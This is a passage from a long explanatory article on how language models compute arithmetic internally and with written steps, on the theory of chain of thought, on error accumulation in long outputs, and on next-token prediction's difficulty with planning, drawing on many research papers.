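To test whether the rules produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was not larger partly because other rules still raised the right answer's score. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant rules on average than those it got right, but together these rules raised the correct answer's score by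 less.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a better algorithm later replaces the bag of heuristics, using copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers published from throughout its training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and they already accounted for most of the accuracy in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of a competing method.

### Adding by rotation

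Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. In the internal states for different numbers, the researchers found one component that grew steadily with the number and several that repeated at regular intervals. They describe the state for a number a with nine quantities:

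a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position goes round once every T numbers. Moving round a circle while rising steadily traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix.

Adding a number then means turning the hand on each dial. On the dial with ten positions, the hand starts at 6 for the number 36. Adding 59 moves it five full turns and nine more places, so it ends at 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with 100 positions, the hand moves from 36 to 95. For a sum such as 70 + 50, the hand goes past the end of this dial and stops at 20, but the steadily growing component can distinguish 120 from 20.

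Using several dials helps because the model's internal state is noisy. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the dial with 100 positions, which makes them easy to confuse, but 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use the dials to improve accuracy, much as people write numbers in decimal digits instead of reading them off a slide rule.

They traced the calculation most closely in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

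1. The network represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence again comes from patching. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted the helix for the original number into its internal state. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real internal state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

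Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs receive the helices of the two numbers and produce the helix of the sum, but they don't show how. The MLPs could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the network.

### Two parallel paths, and a false explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another computes the last digit exactly. An estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 together determine the answer, 95.

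The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95, and it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A person would probably give the same explanation, but it doesn't describe what the network did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

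Nikankin and colleagues think that an account based on repeating components is incomplete, while Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models use a definite algorithm. The choice of models can't explain this disagreement, because both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama 3.

Much of the difference between these accounts comes from describing the network at different levels. The helix describes how the network represents numbers, while the rules describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that depends on the dial with ten positions activates for every result with a certain last digit, and one that depends on the dial with 100 positions activates for a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues would count both as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond at regular intervals, most often of 2, 5, 10 and 100.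 The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this picture, since one deals with approximate size and the other with the last digit.

Researchers still disagree about whether the network first represents the sum and then reads the answer from it, or whether many neurons independently make possible answers more likely. The evidence for a representation of the sum is good in GPT-J but weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods.

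None of these accounts involves adding column by column. That may be partly because small numbers are single tokens in these models, so there are no columns to add. Both research groups note that a model with a separate token for each digit might add differently.

### Why multiplication is harder

When two numbers are added, every carry is 0 or 1, and each digit of the result depends directly on only one digit from each number. Multiplication combines the digits much more. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for each digit cₖ of the product as follows:

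sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and rₖ is the carry to the next place. There is no carry into the first place. The product 47 × 36 works out like this:

| Place k | Products of digits | sₖ | Carry in | Running sum | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
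| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 | 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the digits give 1,692.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. The thousands digit of the result depends on ten of them, four directly and six through the carry. The first and last digits are easier, because the last depends on only one product and one can often guess the first from the leading digits of the two numbers.

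### What ordinary training failed to find

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. They trained the main network, which had two layers with four attention heads each, on 80,800 examples. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first so that the network could produce the digits in the order in which carries arise.

In ordinary training, each problem was followed immediately by its answer. The network got fewer than 1% of new products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds. Neither longer training nor a larger network with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer helped.

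The researchers then trained a network of the original size with written steps that they gradually removed. At first, each example contained the intermediate results between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, these are 48 (from 12 × 4), 360 (from 12 × 30) and their sum, 408. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting network wrote no steps and got all 1,000 test products right.

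In this network, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product in the internal state of a token. When the network produced a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the relevant products from those tokens. Bai and colleagues also found that the network represented the ten digits with repeating components much like those in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The network from ordinary training had no such pattern, and the middle digits of its answers did not depend on all the input digits they should have.

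To test whether the network was missing this intermediate information, Bai and colleagues added a second term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing it. At each digit of the answer, a simple readout had to predict the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, from the outputs of two attention heads. For 47 × 36, the targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. The network learned to multiply with 99% accuracy without seeing written steps.

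Because all three networks were the same size, the ordinary one must have been large enough to hold a working method. Bai and colleagues conclude that its training got stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. A plausible reason is that storing one product of digits hardly helps the network predict a middle digit until it has stored most of the others. Cao and Vempala's guarantee for next-token prediction applies only when training minimises the loss, which did not happen here.

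Both remedies relied on people who knew how to multiply to supply the intermediate results, so these networks did not learn to multiply from predicting the answers alone. They were also very different from a commercial language model, since they were tiny and were trained only on multiplication problems. Bai and colleagues cite another team's model with 2 billion parameters, which reached 95% accuracy after further training on multiplication, so ordinary training does not always fail this badly.

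### Is the difficulty in the way we write numbers?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on many digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the digits in a line and having a network process them all at once, not from multiplication itself. Long multiplication on paper combines only neighbouring digits.

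To support this, Wei lays out the multiplication of two binary numbers on a grid, where each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row. Each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. By applying it repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every pair tested, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits, which took 4,106 steps.

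Wei's result shows that a very simple rule is enough for multiplication, but the comparison with Bai and colleagues' networks is uneven. Wei's grid already contains the products of the digits, and Wei trained the network on the correct state of the grid after each step. The network could also take more steps for longer numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers per forward pass.

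The grid alone did not solve the problem either. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grids also learned the individual step perfectly, but they got every product wrong when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei's experiment is therefore better evidence that combining a grid, a local rule and repetition works than that writing numbers in a line makes multiplication hard. It also covers only binary numbers, as Wei acknowledges.

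### What a single forward pass could compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests that multiplication does not require more steps than a forward pass has layers.

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes many inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Under common assumptions about how precisely a transformer stores its numbers, a single forward pass cannot solve any problem outside TC0.

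Most theorists believe, without proof, that some fairly simple tasks are outside this class. One is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, and nobody knows how to compute the result of an arbitrarily long chain of swaps in a fixed number of layers. Writing down intermediate results helps with such tasks because it allows the model more forward passes.

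Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC0. A circuit can calculate all the products of digits at the same time, because none of them depends on another. It can then add them in a fixed number of layers, without working through a long chain of carries, because threshold gates can count how many of their inputs are 1.

TC0 is only an upper limit, so this does not prove that a particular transformer can multiply. However, Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. When ordinary training fails on this task, it therefore fails to find a method that the network could represent. A network of fixed size would eventually lack the capacity to multiply much longer numbers.

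### How well do current models calculate?

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested commercial and open models on multiplication problems of different lengths. They measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of those digits that are not zero, so 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve of accuracy against difficulty for each model. For factors without zeros, the curves for problems in ordinary numerals imply the following accuracies.

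| Model | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | over 99% | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | over 99% | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | over 99% | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 90% | 21% | under 1% |

The curves fit the results only roughly, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little. The steep fall between three and five digits is clear in all of them.

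Balter and colleagues do not say that they prevented models from writing out steps, so accuracy without any steps may be even lower. The length of the output may matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the original range of problems, which were at most as hard as multiplying five-digit numbers, but it wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. Its accuracy began to fall only when problems were about as hard as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970.

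*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports a broader measurement in which models had to answer without a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The researchers prevented these steps by restricting the format of the output. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. For each model, they estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

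For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. Across all the models, the figure doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed for a correct answer. On this measure, GPT-5.5 reached problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, without writing any itself, and the figure doubled every 437 days. They compare their main trend with an earlier estimate of a 182-day doubling time for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning.

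The three-minute figure is approximate because Ward and colleagues measured human times for only some of the tasks and used estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for many others. Some of the questions also test recall of facts, which involves little reasoning. On the other hand, forcing immediate answers may put models at a disadvantage if their developers trained them to reason in writing.

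The figure is also an average over very different tasks, so we can infer little about arithmetic from it. Ward and colleagues assumed that people had a calculator, which lets anyone multiply two five-digit numbers in seconds. By that standard, this multiplication is one of the easiest tasks, yet GPT-5.4 gets it right less than 1% of the time.

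## What does writing out the steps add, and where does it fail?

A child with pencil and paper can multiply two five-digit numbers by writing down partial results and coming back to them. Language models often fail at this task when they answer without writing out the steps. They can also write down partial results and use them later, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A chain of thought therefore carries part of the calculation, though it may look like an explanation for the reader.

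### A calculation spread over many tokens

To multiply 983 by 43, a model can write one small product per line and keep a running total.

| Product | Running total |
|---|---|
| 900 × 40 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 38,700 |
| 80 × 40 = 3,200 | 41,900 |
| 80 × 3 = 240 | 42,140 |
| 3 × 40 = 120 | 42,260 |
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 42,269 |

Each line needs only one easy multiplication and one addition. Within a single forward pass, information moves from the first layer to the last and cannot return. But once the model has written 38,700, that number becomes input to the next pass, where every layer can process it again. A network with 30 layers that writes 100 tokens can run up to 3,000 layers of calculation in sequence. The calculation can be as long as necessary if the number of tokens is unlimited.

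This works only if each step is small enough for one forward pass. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small networks on written calculations. Given 983 × 43, one network wrote all six partial products correctly. In the format it had learned, the next step was to add all six at once, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal proposes adding the products one at a time, as in the table, but has not tested this.

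### How much the steps can add in theory

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it is allowed to write before answering. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, such as multiplication |
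| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known example where it helps |
| About n | Also tasks that update one of a fixed number of states, such as tracking swapped cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem shows why the number of tokens has to grow with the input. If the model writes the current order of the cups after every swap, each forward pass only needs to apply one swap, but a list of 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 written steps.

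The positive results in the table assume an idealised transformer. Each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, the network's internal numbers become slightly more precise as the text grows, and normalisation, a standard component, takes a more general form. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

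Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided that its internal state grows with the logarithm of the input length. For example, the network could write each gate's output as one token, looking up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, including a general form of the cup problem. On the three tasks that seem to require working in sequence, networks that wrote out steps succeeded with few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed.

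*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the result that a transformer with no limit on its number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. But a Turing machine stores its data on a tape and must move along it one cell at a time, so it runs ordinary programs slowly. A program that takes t steps on a normal computer may take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and in the older proofs the transformer needs one token for each of those t² steps.

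*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this overhead. In its construction, the model records every change to memory as an address and a value. An attention head reads an address by finding the most recent entry for it. A program of t steps on an input of length n then needs about t × log²(n + t) tokens, or t × log(n + t) if it doesn't multiply or divide. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 steps. Ignoring constant factors, this would take 100 million tokens with the constructions in the older proofs and about 130,000 with the new one.

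However, the network in this construction must get wider as inputs and calculations get longer. Two other versions keep the width fixed, but one passes vectors as well as tokens from step to step and the other adds a recurrent layer. Nobody knows whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width can be as efficient.

### Training text that contains the steps

These theorems don't establish whether training on next-token prediction finds the right parameters. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear model learns to approximate it. A linear model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and has no further layers.

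On its own, such a model cannot even calculate "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. No weighted sum of a and b separates the right cases. With one intermediate token, c, it becomes easy:

c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. Malach's proof extends this to any number of steps. Each token comes from one weighted sum, and a long enough chain of these sums can carry out any computer program.

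For written steps to help, the training texts must contain them as intermediate tokens. With teacher forcing, each step is then a training example, and the model only has to learn how to get from one step to the next. Without the steps, some functions are practically impossible to learn. In the parity problem, for example, the model must work out from examples which bits of an input matter and whether an odd number of them are 1. In some settings, gradient descent needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with n, the number of bits. With about log n intermediate tokens, a linear model can learn parity efficiently.

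Someone who already knows the procedure has to write these tokens, and Malach concedes that such data may be expensive or impossible to obtain. Ordinary text contains only some of it, for instance in arithmetic textbooks. The theorem therefore explains how a model can learn a method through prediction when the texts demonstrate it, but doesn't guarantee that a model will discover a method from answers alone.

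Malach also trained a simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention heads on four-digit multiplications with the steps written out. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new products right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in another group's test. Bai and colleagues' transformers, trained on the same kind of problem without steps, had stayed below 1%. The steps were not enough for every network. A transformer with 70 million parameters, trained on the same texts, got only 72% of the individual digits right.

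### Do errors have to pile up?

A longer calculation also offers more opportunities for mistakes. If each of n steps fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, the chance of making no errors is about 13%. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are unsuited to long outputs. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports his view that such models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

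The calculation is correct, but it assumes that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent and that they can't be corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption. Many tokens hardly matter or are almost certain, and only a few key tokens decide whether the answer is correct. If 20 of the 200 tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of 0.01%, the whole text is correct 80% of the time instead of 13%. The probability still falls exponentially as the number of key tokens grows, and in a long multiplication nearly every digit is a key token.

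Repair changes the result more fundamentally. Suppose a calculation that is on track stays on track at the next step with probability c, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. The probability Pₜ of being on track after step t is then

Pₜ = c × Pₜ₋₁ + r × (1 − Pₜ₋₁)

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this formula for a model that repeatedly revises a whole answer, but it also applies to steps. If c is 0.99 and r is 0, Pₜ falls towards zero, as in LeCun's argument. If c stays the same but r is 0.2, Pₜ settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, however long the calculation is.

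Models correct some of their errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of them sometimes noticed and corrected the mistake, including those whose developers had not advertised training for this. But the inserted mistakes clearly reduced the number of correct answers from every model except DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to reason at length. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) suggests that this ability is weak because a typical corpus contains few examples of an error followed immediately by its correction.

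Errors can also make further errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Teacher forcing gives a model no practice at continuing after its own mistakes, a gap called exposure bias. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) attributes the decline in quality over long outputs to this gap. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the effect simply, with a failure rate of ε(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ at step t, where c here measures the influence of earlier errors. With ε and c both at 0.01, the rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has fitted the formula to data.

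*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* provides some direct evidence. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes in earlier digits should not affect it. Yet two models, one of them Mistral-7B, predicted the last digit more accurately when given the correct earlier digits than when continuing from their own. The models may have treated the wrong digits as a sign that the text was unreliable and continued it accordingly. Ravfogel and colleagues observed something similar when false sentences lowered the probability of a true one.

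The formula therefore doesn't set a general limit. The result depends on how often a particular model errs on a particular task, whether it detects the error, and whether the error affects what follows, and only experiments can determine these.

### Long puzzles and disputed failures

In an early attempt, *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph, with partial results as points and arrows showing which results go into the next one. For 7 × 49, the graph contains the products of the digits, the carry and the sums. GPT-4's performance fell as these graphs became deeper. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen in training instead of carrying out the algorithm. The study predates models trained to reason at length.

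In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested such models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A program checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens.

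On the easiest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had most of their tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help either. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

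*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections. The clearest is about another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the test marked models wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. The results for those sizes are not evidence about reasoning.

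For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen points to the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, which take 511 moves, or only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing a replication in which one stopped "to avoid making this too long". Even a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would produce a flawless 10,000-token list less than 37% of the time.

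When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. The result shows that a model can know the method and still fail to list the moves, but not that it could carry out the method itself, because a computer runs the program. Apple's experiment is therefore better evidence that the models execute steps unreliably or give up than that they can't reason. It also used models that their developers have since replaced.

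### A million steps without an error

The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one is easy to find from the current position and the previous move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that used this to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER called a language model separately for each move, repeating the call until one answer was three votes ahead of the others.

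Voting works so well because the errors have to coincide. Suppose each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If the calls are independent, the correct answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one decision in a million is wrong, and the chance of completing all the moves without an error is 34%. With k = 4, that chance rises to 99%. A single chain with 99% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of finishing without an error. LeCun's formula still holds for the sequence of decisions, but ε is so small that n can be very large before an error becomes likely.

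In the experiment, voting decided most steps after three rounds, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially. A few steps took much longer, which suggests that the model erred repeatedly at some positions and that its errors were therefore not fully independent. To reduce such shared errors, MAKER also discards answers that show warning signs, a method called red-flagging.

The designers divided the task into steps and their program counted the votes, so the model only had to make single moves reliably. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that errors in long executions need not pile up, but weak evidence about what a model can do in one continuous chain of thought. The method also needs a task that someone can divide into small steps, and the model must give the right answer at each step more often than any particular wrong one.

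### Training a model to follow a procedure

Two studies from 2026 tried to make the model itself carry out an algorithm. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit. They first trained it on the separate operations: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and attaching a digit to the front of a number. They then trained it on complete written calculations. For 5847 × 2, the model writes that 7 × 2 is 14, puts down 4 and carries 1, then calculates 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and so on until it reaches 11,694.

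Before the last stage of training, the model got at least 99% of the separate operations right. Afterwards, it got 42.1% of the complete multiplications right. If its errors had been independent and as rare as in the separate tests, it would have got about 91% right with five-digit numbers. Something else must have caused the extra failures. The model may have lost track of its position in the calculation, or the last stage may have made it worse at some of the operations. A copy trained only on the complete calculations got 13.5% right, so training on the separate operations first seems to have helped.

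An outside program may account for some of the improvement. The model often stopped before finishing, so Ben Slama and Armetta added a loop that prompted it to continue, up to ten times. The loop kept the procedure going but did no arithmetic and corrected no mistakes. The researchers describe the loop as part of their method. If the comparison model ran without it, the gain from training was smaller than it looks.

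The choice of steps greatly affected how well Kasliwal's small networks did division. The first format made the network guess large multiples of the divisor, and it solved 4% of the problems in a small test. A person found a better procedure, which worked through the number digit by digit, as in school, and the network solved 56% after learning to follow it. Both versions used staged training that began with easier operations, so the staging alone doesn't explain the difference. In a larger test, the network using the digit-by-digit format solved 86.7% of problems with a single-digit divisor.

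Training on ordinary text before the arithmetic also helped. Networks that had barely trained on Wikipedia articles got at most 2% of all problems right, while the best network with longer Wikipedia training reached 37%. Kasliwal's explanation is that networks without the longer training could not learn the format of the written steps. Each configuration was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

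What the networks learned remained fragile. When the training data returned to addition and subtraction, accuracy on the division problems fell from 86.7% to zero. The networks added numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly but failed all 486 additions of four-digit numbers, which never appeared in training. They had learned the procedure only for the lengths they had seen, whereas a child who has learned column addition can add another column. The tokeniser may be partly responsible for the failure on four-digit numbers, because it splits them irregularly.

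## Can a next-word predictor plan ahead and search?

In a long multiplication, every written step follows from the ones before it. Many problems have no such procedure, so people have to search for a solution, testing each step and going back when one fails. They may also plan, which here means deciding a later part of a text before writing an earlier part, as when a crime writer picks the culprit before starting chapter one.

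A language model writes from left to right and cannot erase what it has written. To plan, it has to work out a later token inside the network before writing an earlier one. To search, it has to either compare alternatives inside the network or write down its failed attempts.

### What finished solutions leave out

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to reach a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, give an example with the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18. One solution has three lines:

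74 + 24 = 98

36 + 44 = 80

98 − 80 = 18

The third line is easy to predict from the first two. The first is hard to predict because six pairs of numbers and four operations give 24 possible openings, and nothing in the text explains why this one was chosen. Whoever found the solution may have tried dozens of combinations, but the finished text, like a published proof, leaves out the failed attempts.

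### A puzzle with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reduced this difficulty to a single choice. Their puzzle, the path-star task, uses a graph in which several separate arms lead away from one central node. Suppose that node 7 is the centre and has two arms:

7 → 31 → 58 → 4

7 → 12 → 90 → 66

The model receives the six links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (4). It has to write the path 7, 31, 58, 4. The path is easy to find by working backward from the goal, because only 58 leads to 4 and only 31 leads to 58.

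With teacher forcing, however, the model predicts each node from the true nodes before it. To predict 58, it receives 7 and 31 and only has to find the link that begins with 31. The same lookup gives every later node, so the model can predict them without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

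The shortcut doesn't work for the first node after the start, since 7 leads to both 31 and 12. A model that guesses between two arms and looks up everything else has a loss of 0.69 nats on that node and almost none on the others. Its average loss over a path of 20 nodes is about 0.03 nats per token.

That remaining loss could still teach the model to choose the right arm, but it gives little guidance. The model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and if it gets one step wrong, its choice is no better than a guess. If the model had to pick the right operation out of ten at each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and the loss would not show which of the others came close. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time to learn the first node grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bai and colleagues' networks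 may have failed on the middle digits of products for a similar reason.

The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch, OpenAI's older GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs and was tested on new graphs of the same shape. All of them chose the correct path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. Mamba's failure suggests that the transformer design is not the cause.

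Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end at least 95% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where the models had trouble learning even the training examples. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it still did no better than chance. The shortcut therefore keeps the model from learning to trace an arm from the tokens that could have taught it how, and leaves only the first node, the hardest token, to learn from.

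### Why retrying does not repair the model

The argument that errors compound over a long text assumes that each step is usually right. An outside program can then detect an occasional mistake, go back and ask the model again. In the path-star task, however, the model's first choice is unrelated to the goal. Voting among many samples, as in the MAKER system, does not help, because the correct arm gets no more votes than the others.

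A program could still try every arm and check which one ends at the goal. With two arms, this would take at most two attempts, but the program would be making the decision and the model would only be following links. A problem that required ten such decisions in a row, with five options each, would have almost ten million routes to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan are therefore right that no program added afterwards can extract a plan from this model, because the model has not learned one.

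### Changing what the model has to predict

One remedy is to hide the true path during training. This "teacherless" method, which other researchers had designed to speed up text generation, replaces the earlier nodes of the answer with placeholder tokens. The model must then predict every node from the graph alone, so it cannot use the lookup. In the training runs that Bachmann and Nagarajan examined, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked back towards the start, although the training did not specify that order.

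A second remedy keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer, so the model writes 4, 58, 31, 7. It can then find each node with a single lookup, without having to make a decision. GPT-2 Large solved the following shares of new puzzles.

| Graph | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
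| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

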